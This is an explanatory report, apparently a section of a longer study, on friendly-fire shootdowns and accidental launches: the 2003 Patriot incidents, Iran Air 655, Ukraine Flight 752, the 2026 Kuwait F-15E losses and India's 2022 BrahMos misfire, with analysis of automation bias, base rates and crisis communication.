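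Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had lived with the battalion before the invasion, relied partly on unnamed sources in describing the shootdown. Those sources said the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or a jet, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's system also misidentified the jet flying with White's as a ballistic missile. That battery had more time, and despite an order to launch, its officers checked the flight data and held their fire.

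A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post there when an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The crew said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

### Why a rare error was a common cause of firing

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly fire. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

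Suppose, using invented figures, that a battery's radar detects 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The computer raises an alarm for 99% of missiles and 0.1% of friendly aircraft. For each missile there will be, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or just under 50%. A crew that fires at every alarm will shoot at friendly aircraft about as often as at enemy missiles, even though the computer correctly raises no alarm for 99.9% of friendly aircraft.

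The same computer can be trustworthy in one war and dangerous in another:

| Friendly aircraft per missile | True alarms per missile | False alarms per missile | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 4 | 80% |

The Army had prepared Patriot crews for something like the situation in the table's first row, a heavy missile attack in which nearly every alarm is real and hesitation gets people killed. The Defense Science Board put the actual ratio in Iraq at 4,000 to 1. Patriot's real record was much better than the invented 80%, because the computers corrected most false tracks on their own and crews caught some of the others.

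A second radar helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both have the same error rates and friendly aircraft outnumber enemy targets 1,000 to 1. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same friendly aircraft only once in a million times, and about 0.1% of the alarms they agree on will be false. But if the second radar repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about a third of those shared alarms will be false. Central Command's account of White's death describes roughly this problem. The two batteries and their headquarters treated one another's reports as confirmation, although the same kind of equipment was tracking the same aircraft and could make the same mistake.

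### Hawley on watching a machine that is usually right

The Defense Science Board was not surprised by the IFF failures, because Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. The board also found that Patriot, radar planes and warships did not share data nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, it criticized Patriot for running largely automatically and recommended giving operators more control.

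Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had been studying Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's head of air defence, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that long stretches without a failure encourage automation bias, and that when the machine does fail, people need time to work out what is happening before they can step in. If a crew lacks the skill to overrule the computer, the system is in effect fully automatic, even with people at the controls.

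Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way and not firing would be catastrophic. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among ordinary air traffic. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

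The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic operation after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Later tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified its targets, but training did not cover this. The Army's studies of how people used Patriot also did not mention the warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, although the ship's crew had faced similar problems.

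The Army's own board of inquiry largely supports Hawley, although people who turn out to be right sometimes make their warnings sound clearer than they were. The board criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. An investigator told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

### What the armed forces changed

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. The rule could have left them unable to stop a ballistic missile, which can arrive before anyone gets permission, but Iraq fired no more of these at them. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches in 2017.

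According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. It has the same effect as standby without its hidden danger, because an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and began teaching trainees to question the computer's classification. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

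Training improved much less than equipment. Hawley's team showed that crews could build expertise by practising hard, unfamiliar cases. Units bought the extra simulators, but the Army did little to reorganize its teaching around such cases. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they had mastered Patriot, which takes years. In a field test of software meant to fix the faults of 2003, crews still made similar friendly-fire errors far too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

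### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones.

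Within two days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es, though many people had assumed that ground-based missiles were to blame (The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026). A former US fighter pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* found this "perplexing". A pilot should first send an IFF signal and, if no friendly reply comes back, go and look. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a lawful target merely because it is flying past. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on.

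Central Command does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list the three jets as lost to friendly fire, but the figures do not explain why it happened. In June, three Iranian airmen said on state television that they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from very low altitude in two old F-5 jets, and that the raid confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the Americans. The airmen had covered their faces and wore no insignia. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, notes that even the report of a single Kuwaiti jet remains uncorroborated.

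### Is automation to blame?

If the reports from Kuwait are right, a pilot made the same mistake three times in daylight, which is a reason for caution about treating the Patriot accidents as proof that automation causes friendly fire. The headline of New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* linked the shootdown to the peril of AI systems, although the article also cited the Wall Street Journal's report. No public evidence so far shows that AI played a part.

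Other recent cases also seem to have had mainly human causes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet returning to its aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. On 4 December 2026, an American fighter shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz while both were apparently defending ships against Iranian drones and missiles. A drone boat rescued the F-16's pilot. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting".

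The base-rate problem applies to pilots too. A Kuwaiti pilot who expected Iranian aircraft that morning had reason to be afraid, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, but many American jets were also flying. To compare how well people and computers handle this problem, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft each correctly left alone. Public reports don't give that number for Kuwait.

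Still, automation made some things worse in 2003. A commander can ground a pilot who makes a terrible mistake, but the over-broad definition that led to the Tornado being shot down would have kept misleading crews until someone rewrote it. False tracks misled several crews at once, who then reassured one another. In Hawley's account, a routine order led to White's death because the officer who gave it had lost track of what the machine would do next. Hawley thinks armies still need automation, since people cannot keep up with a mass missile attack, but that they should learn where a particular system can be trusted and switch it to a more manual mode elsewhere.

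### Why the allies did not quarrel

Britain had no reason to suspect that the United States had meant to kill two of its airmen, because the two countries were fighting the same war and British officers served in the headquarters that ran it. Allies read practically none of these accidents as deliberate, so the later stages in the invented table of wars per year hardly affect the result.

The British could also check what had happened, because their inquiry had the wreckage, the Tornado's flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. It thanked the US Army for its help. Both governments announced their findings on 14 May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Most of the factors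 the British listed concerned the American side, which could have started an argument, but the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The friction that surfaced was minor. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that trouble getting US technical data in a usable format helped to delay the British report.

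Kuwait acknowledged its mistake within hours, and Central Command's first statement thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support. Nobody had died, and Washington needed Kuwait's bases while Kuwait needed protection from Iran. This made it easier for both governments to accept a brief explanation and wait for a fuller one.

None of this protects anyone during the accident. The F-16 pilot near Najaf fired on fellow Americans after detecting a radar signal, and the incident did not escalate because both sides soon learned who the other was. If the radar had belonged to a hostile country that was not yet at war, the pilot's missile would have been the first shot, and its government would have had little reason to believe it was a mistake.

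## Airliners shot down by air defences in 1988 and 2020

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. Neither accident involved AI. Both happened during confrontations between the United States and Iran, so the government that fired could not rely on the kind of trust that kept Britain and the United States from quarrelling in 2003.

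### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

By 1988 the Iran-Iraq War had spread to merchant ships in the Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting tankers there. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders reminded captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The main American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's Aegis tapes to reconstruct the accident second by second in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

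That morning Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the Vincennes. The ship opened fire on the boats at 10:13 local time and entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 10:17 Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport where Iran's air force had recently stationed F-14 fighters. The airliner's route led towards the Vincennes. A standing order told American crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

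The operator also checked the aircraft's identification signal. The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight. But the operator's equipment picked up replies only from a set distance, which had to be adjusted by hand as the aircraft moved, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to Bandar Abbas. The investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s used, and the operator announced an F-14.

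From then on, the crew's picture of the aircraft drifted away from the Aegis data:

| | Aegis data | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian only | Civilian and military |
| Altitude around launch | About 12,900 feet, climbing | Often about 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |

Fogarty's team thought that one supervisor who remembered 7,800 feet had seen the altitude of the wreck as it fell. That cannot explain why crew members reported a descent before the missiles left the ship. A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the label to 4131 to match another ship's. Minutes later, the fleet's data network used 4474 for a friendly aircraft flying at 448 knots more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that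 aircraft's data. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the network itself, but anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the approaching aircraft less than four minutes before deciding to fire. Its pilots did not answer radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away. An operator then had to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one, because the officer in charge of air defence had not completed the authorization. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about seven minutes after take-off.

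### Why correct data did not prevent the error

The crew of the Vincennes trusted each other rather than the ship's Aegis system, which had the correct data, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted a computer that was wrong. Fogarty concluded that Captain Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of information.

The design of the displays was partly to blame. The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared on smaller consoles, which Rogers usually left to operators with more training in reading them. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had one of these consoles directly in front of them but did not look at it. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and those people had been reliable before.

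Navy medical experts suggested that "scenario fulfillment" had occurred, in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The crew had good reasons to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend and Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with US ships in April. The sailor who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending was already sure it was an F-14, and became agitated enough to start shouting the reports.

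Some people read the data correctly. An officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing and told Rogers that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors recognized a routine pilgrim flight. They remembered telling their tactical officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not heading for the Sides. The two ships shared radar tracks, but Rogers does not appear to have learned of the judgements made on the Sides.

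The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering. If Crowe was right, a better display alone would not have saved the passengers. The Navy would also have had to stop treating silence as a sign of hostility, because the airline pilot, in Fogarty's view, was probably too busy climbing to listen to the emergency frequency.

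### How Washington and Tehran explained the shootdown

The United States quickly admitted that it had shot down an airliner. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, John Buche remembers seeing Crowe explain the mistake on television on 3 July. But the details it gave were wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, the Navy at first said that the airliner had been descending towards the ship, had transmitted on a frequency reserved for fighters and had refused repeated requests to identify itself.

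ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, held an extraordinary session on 13 and 14 July at Iran's request and ordered an investigation. *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane* records that both governments agreed to cooperate. The investigators found that the aircraft had flown like an airliner and that only one of the warnings had identified it specifically. Crowe had called the pilots' failure to answer "significantly negligent", but *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) found no fault with their qualifications or fitness.

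The Pentagon corrected most of its account in August. It admitted the error but cleared Rogers and the crew, and President Reagan's spokesman attributed the accident to the war between Iran and Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Some of the crew later received medals, and the United States had not formally apologized by 2018, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018).

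Iranian officials argued that such an advanced warship could not have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. The American inquiry made it easier to suspect that the attack was deliberate, because it showed that the ship's computers had recorded correct data about the aircraft. Victims find it harder to believe that a crew made an honest mistake when its weapon has more capable sensors.

In May 1989 Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice and stressed that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. The two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranian victims, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. The settlement came nearly eight years after the airliner was shot down, too late to calm the crisis of 1988.

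### Did the shootdown help to end the Iran–Iraq War?

Iran accepted the Security Council's ceasefire resolution on 18 July 1988, fifteen days after the shootdown. According to a common argument, it did so because its leaders believed that the United States had killed the passengers on purpose, concluded that it was joining the war on Iraq's side, and decided that they could no longer win. In his letter accepting the resolution, President Ali Khamenei did cite the shootdown as a sign that the war was spreading.

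The letter is weak evidence of what the leaders thought in private, because blaming American brutality made a defeat easier to explain at home. Iran had other strong reasons to end the war. Iraq had been winning on the ground since April, and on one day that month US forces had sunk or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. The shootdown may have affected the timing, but Iran probably would not have fought on for long without it.

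If the argument is right, an accident that Iran took for a deliberate attack helped to end its war with Iraq. But Iran was exhausted and could not hope to defeat the US Navy. A stronger or less exhausted government that also believed the attack was deliberate might have retaliated.

### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US and allied forces used. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so it put its air defences on high alert and moved mobile launchers close to Tehran's international airport, which stayed open. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) compares Iran's account of that night with public evidence and classified intelligence.

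One of the launchers was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Iran says that the crew moved it 100 metres shortly before 5 a.m. and did not properly realign its direction system. In its first report, Iran gave the error as 107 degrees and said that it had started a "hazard chain", according to DW. Its final report gave 105 degrees. On the operator's screen, an airliner climbing out of the airport to the south-east would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

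Flight 752 took off at 6:12. By Iran's timeline, the operator detected it at 6:13:56 and classified it as a threat. At 6:14:19 the operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message never arrived. Having heard nothing, the operator fired one missile twenty seconds later and another half a minute after that. Iran's final report concluded that the second probably did not affect the aircraft, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The aircraft crashed at 6:18.

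An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but Iran's own timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and firing. The operator could also have waited, because Iran says its rules required permission from the coordination centre before firing. Such a rule protects airliners only if crews hold their fire when they lose contact with the centre.

The Canadian team accepted that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, but not that one operator's errors explained the accident. A misaligned launcher shows an aircraft in the wrong direction, but the crew should still have seen its speed and climb correctly. Nine other flights had left the airport that morning, four of them after the crew supposedly moved the launcher. Those four should have appeared to come from the wrong direction, so the operator's superiors had several chances to notice the fault.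 Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Canadians found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert.

Iran's armed forces had also approved Flight 752's departure. They had taken over the clearance of civilian departures after the missile strike on Iraq so that air defence crews would not mistake an airliner for an enemy aircraft. So some people in the military knew what the aircraft was, but Iran has never shown that they told the launcher crew.

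### Three days of denial

Iranian officials said at first that an engine had caught fire, and dismissed reports of a missile as "psychological warfare". Yet an Iranian airline pilot had told the control tower about seeing missiles as Flight 752 went down. Bulldozers cleared wreckage from the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. On 9 January Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, perhaps unintentionally. Videos of the missiles soon appeared online. Iran admitted responsibility late on 10 January. President Hassan Rouhani called it an "unforgivable mistake", while the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, partly blamed "US adventurism".

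The denials made Iran's later account less believable, even where it was probably true. When Iran published its first report on the misaligned launcher in July 2020, a senior Ukrainian official called it "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often, according to SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*. Iran's final report also blamed the Ukrainian airline for not following the news on social media. The airline replied that Iran had given it no warning. The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made it possible.

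None of the countries whose citizens died was fighting Iran, and their governments treated the shootdown as a crime or a reckless accident rather than an attack on them. They sought redress through negotiations and courts. Iran offered $150,000 to each victim's family, and its military prosecutors indicted ten unnamed people. In July 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

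### What would have changed the outcome

Closing the airspace around Tehran for a few hours would have saved everyone on Flight 752. Iran had rated the risk of mistaking departing airliners for enemies as "low", but at 3:40 a.m. the United States barred its airlines from Iranian airspace because of the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the distribution list for that notice. A government planning a surprise attack has a reason to keep its airspace open, because closing it can reveal the plan. Iran no longer had that reason by 2:27 a.m., when Iranian media announced the missile strike, nearly four hours before Flight 752 took off.

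Closing the airspace would have been harder in 1988, because airline routes covered at least half of the Gulf and fighting could break out anywhere. But the gunboats fired at the helicopter about half an hour before Flight 655 took off, and the Bandar Abbas tower had warned airlines of fighting before. If someone had told the tower about this attack, a short delay to the flight would have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

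A shared radio channel might also have saved Flight 655. The Vincennes had one radio that could reach civilian aircraft. It was tuned to the emergency frequency, and changing frequencies could take an hour, so the crew could not hear the pilot talking to air traffic controllers. At about the moment Rogers fired, the pilot was reporting a routine climb through 12,000 feet. Warships needed to reach the controllers as well as the pilots. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had obeyed another US warship's order to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

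In 2020 communication failed within Iran's own armed forces. A working line between the launcher and the people who had cleared the flight would have been more useful than a hotline to Washington, which would have helped only if it had convinced Iran that no counterattack was coming.

A government that promptly admits shooting down an airliner can protect later flights. Departures from Tehran resumed about an hour and a half after Flight 752 crashed, while officials were still blaming the engine. If Iran had admitted the cause at once, airlines would have had a reason to stay away and investigators would have had a chance to see the wreckage in place. The American experience in 1988 suggests that a government should confirm what it knows and say which details it has not checked.

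An independent investigation can test those details. In 1988 both governments cooperated with ICAO's investigators, who contradicted parts of the US Navy's account. Under international rules, Iran was responsible for investigating the 2020 shootdown because the aircraft had crashed there, and its investigators treated the military's decisions as outside their remit. Canada has since pressed ICAO to require more independence when a state investigates a shootdown by its own forces.

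## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It crashed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and had fought three wars, yet India took two days to acknowledge the launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) notes that a Soviet missile strayed into China in September 1986, although many reports called the Indian launch the first accident of its kind between nuclear-armed states.

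### How an inspection became a launch

The most detailed Indian account comes from a lawsuit. The government dismissed three officers over the launch, and one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, challenged the decision in the Delhi High Court. In its reply, reported by The Economic Times, the air force said that a convoy with a mobile launcher carrying live missiles was about to move as part of an inspection. Combat connectors link each missile to the launcher's electronics through a junction box. According to the air force, the convoy commander should have made sure that all the connectors were unplugged before the launcher moved, but did not.

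The air force says that the launcher's commander launched the connected missile, and that the rest of the crew knew about the connectors and failed to intervene. Sharma says that a squadron leader and a visiting air commodore overrode safety messages on the screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force calls the accusation against the air commodore baseless. In a later filing, reported in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), Sharma added that the written procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles. Sharma also said that the commanding officer had changed the mission without telling him, and that the crew demonstrated a version with three missiles instead of one.

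NDTV describes the firing as part of a "simulation exercise". The crew was most likely rehearsing a launch for an inspector on a launcher that could really fire, though no public document confirms this. Nothing suggests that AI played a part. If Sharma is right about the warnings, the computer was correct and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

Nobody could stop the missile after launch, since the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism. Pakistani radar detected it at 6.43 p.m. Pakistani time near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west. It then turned north-west, crossed the border three minutes after it was first detected and crashed at 6.50. A Pakistani air force officer quoted by Dawn (2022) said that it flew at 40,000 feet, in the same altitude range as nearby airliners.

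Indian officials later said that the launch was near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala more likely than Sirsa because India has a known BrahMos base there. At the speed Pakistan reported, the missile would have taken three to four minutes to cover that distance, so Pakistan may have missed about the first third of the flight.

### The first two days

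Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Indian air force officers shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch. India did not tell Pakistan about the shutdown over the hotline between the two armies, although this was probably the most reassuring thing India could have said.

According to the same sources, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists cites Indian press reports that Pakistan also stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March.

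The public knew very little on the evening of the launch. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022) recounts that the first Pakistani news report described the crash of a private plane whose only occupant was safe. The next day Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, announced that a "certainly unarmed" object from India had come down and that India would have to explain it. Senior Pakistani officers thought at this point an Indian test had gone wrong. India said nothing in public, and a US congressional staffer told The Caravan that Indian diplomats in Washington had dismissed the story as a fabrication. Late that night Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires to protest, according to Business Standard's *Pakistan summons Indian Charge d'Affaires over alleged airspace violation*.

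India admitted the launch on 11 March. In a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), it called the accident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The next day, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called this explanation "simplistic" in *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022) and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept.

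India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament on 15 March that India had "later learnt" where the missile landed. This might explain a few hours of silence, but it cannot explain why India stayed silent after Iftikhar's briefing. India did not need to know where the missile had landed to warn Pakistan that it had launched one by mistake.

### From technical malfunction to human error

In that speech, Singh promised to review procedures and did not mention a malfunction. Serving and retired officers told The Wire (2022) that this pointed to human error. On 23 August the air force announced that a court of inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures. The government dismissed them the same day (Kadidal, 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*).

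India had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. In January it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a crew's mistake worries buyers less than a faulty missile does. The explanation may still be true, and the detail about the connectors makes it more credible. But if the procedures were as unclear as Sharma says, dismissing three people would not have made them clearer.

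No outsider has been able to establish why the missile was launched. The Indian government used a special power to dismiss the officers over the launch without a court martial. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Hassan, 2024) quotes the air force's argument that a court martial would have made secrets public.

### Pakistani doubts that it was an accident

Many Pakistani experts think India fired the missile on purpose. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to head the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces, said in September 2022 that a nuclear-capable missile could not have flown without political approval and days of planning. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that most of the Pakistani strategists they interviewed or read believed India was testing Pakistan's response.

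Hassan's evidence includes the missile's sharp turn towards Pakistan, India's failure to warn airliners and its silence afterwards. Atia Ali Kazmi, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, adds that such a missile has too many safeguards for a crew to launch it by mistake, and that missiles should be inert when crews move them.

An accident can explain all of this. Indian defence sources have said the missile followed a route meant for wartime, which would explain the turn. A crew that does not expect to launch has no reason to warn airliners, and embarrassment is enough to explain the silence. Kidwai's argument depends on the BrahMos being a nuclear weapon, but US Air Force intelligence lists it as conventional. Kazmi is right that several safeguards must have failed, but the court filings describe such a series of failures.

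The lawsuit is also hard to reconcile with a secret plan, because a government hiding a deliberate launch would have been unwise to dismiss an officer who could expose it in court. The Indian government's lawyer told the judges in March 2023 that the misfire had embarrassed India and could have led to war, The Wire reports. None of this rules out a deliberate launch, but an accident is much more likely. The doubts still matter because people who believe India fired this missile on purpose will be slower to accept that a later launch was an accident.

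### Why the agreements did not produce a warning

India and Pakistan had several agreements that might have led to a prompt warning. The most relevant was the 1991 *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, which requires the country responsible for an inadvertent violation to investigate promptly and inform the other air force of the results "without delay". In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary writes that India's two-day delay appears to have broken this rule. India could reply that the rule concerns the results of an investigation, which takes time, and that most of the agreement is about aircraft. It would be harder for India to defend the delay under another article, which says that each side should promptly report urgent matters of flight safety over the telephone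 line between the two army headquarters. A supersonic missile among airliners is surely such a matter.

A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The text, in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Ballistic missiles are powered for the first few minutes and then follow a predictable path, while cruise missiles are powered throughout their flight and can manoeuvre. Pakistan had proposed including cruise missiles, but India refused, according to the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a think tank in Islamabad. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts India's 48-hour delay with the three-day rule, although an accidental launch cannot be announced in advance.

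In 2007, the two countries also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires immediate notice of an accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could spread radioactive fallout or risk a nuclear war. India says the BrahMos is not a nuclear weapon, and invoking the agreement would have undermined that position. The agreement may not have been in force anyway. The Indian High Commission in Islamabad says the two governments extended it for five years from 20 February 2017, so without another renewal it would have lapsed 17 days before the launch.

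The army hotline had no such limits. According to the Stimson Center (2024), the officers at each end had promised in February 2021 to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Pakistan could have called too, and apparently did not, but India was the side that knew what had happened. Clary suggests that Indian officials may have waited because they hoped Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, which could reveal military secrets.

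### Why Pakistan held back

Pakistan's restraint during the missile's seven-minute flight needs a different explanation from its restraint afterwards, because nobody in Pakistan could yet have known whether the missile carried a live warhead or where it would land. Pakistani officials said they did not try to shoot it down because their peacetime rules differ from their wartime ones. They may not have been able to anyway. Experts cited by The Wire put the range of Pakistan's new Chinese-made air-defence missiles at only about 25 km against cruise missiles.

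The peacetime rules reflected a calm period. The ceasefire in Kashmir, the region both countries claim, had held for a year. India was preoccupied with its border with China, and Pakistan with its border with Afghanistan. India had also launched only one missile, and a serious attack would probably have involved many.

After the crash, the lack of casualties mattered most. Clary cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating until officials assessed the site and found no meaningful damage. The limited harm was partly luck. Bloomberg's sources say the missile "didn't arm itself" because it never reached its intended destination, so it may have been carrying a warhead that did not go off.

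The harmless crash was also evidence of an accident, but how much such evidence reassures a government depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident is 25 times as likely as an attack to end in one harmless crash. Officers who initially see a 20% chance of an attack (odds of 1 to 4) would lower it to about 1% (1 to 100) after the crash. In a war, the same officers might be 99.9% sure that an incoming missile is deliberate (999 to 1), and the same crash would still leave them nearly 98% sure (about 40 to 1).

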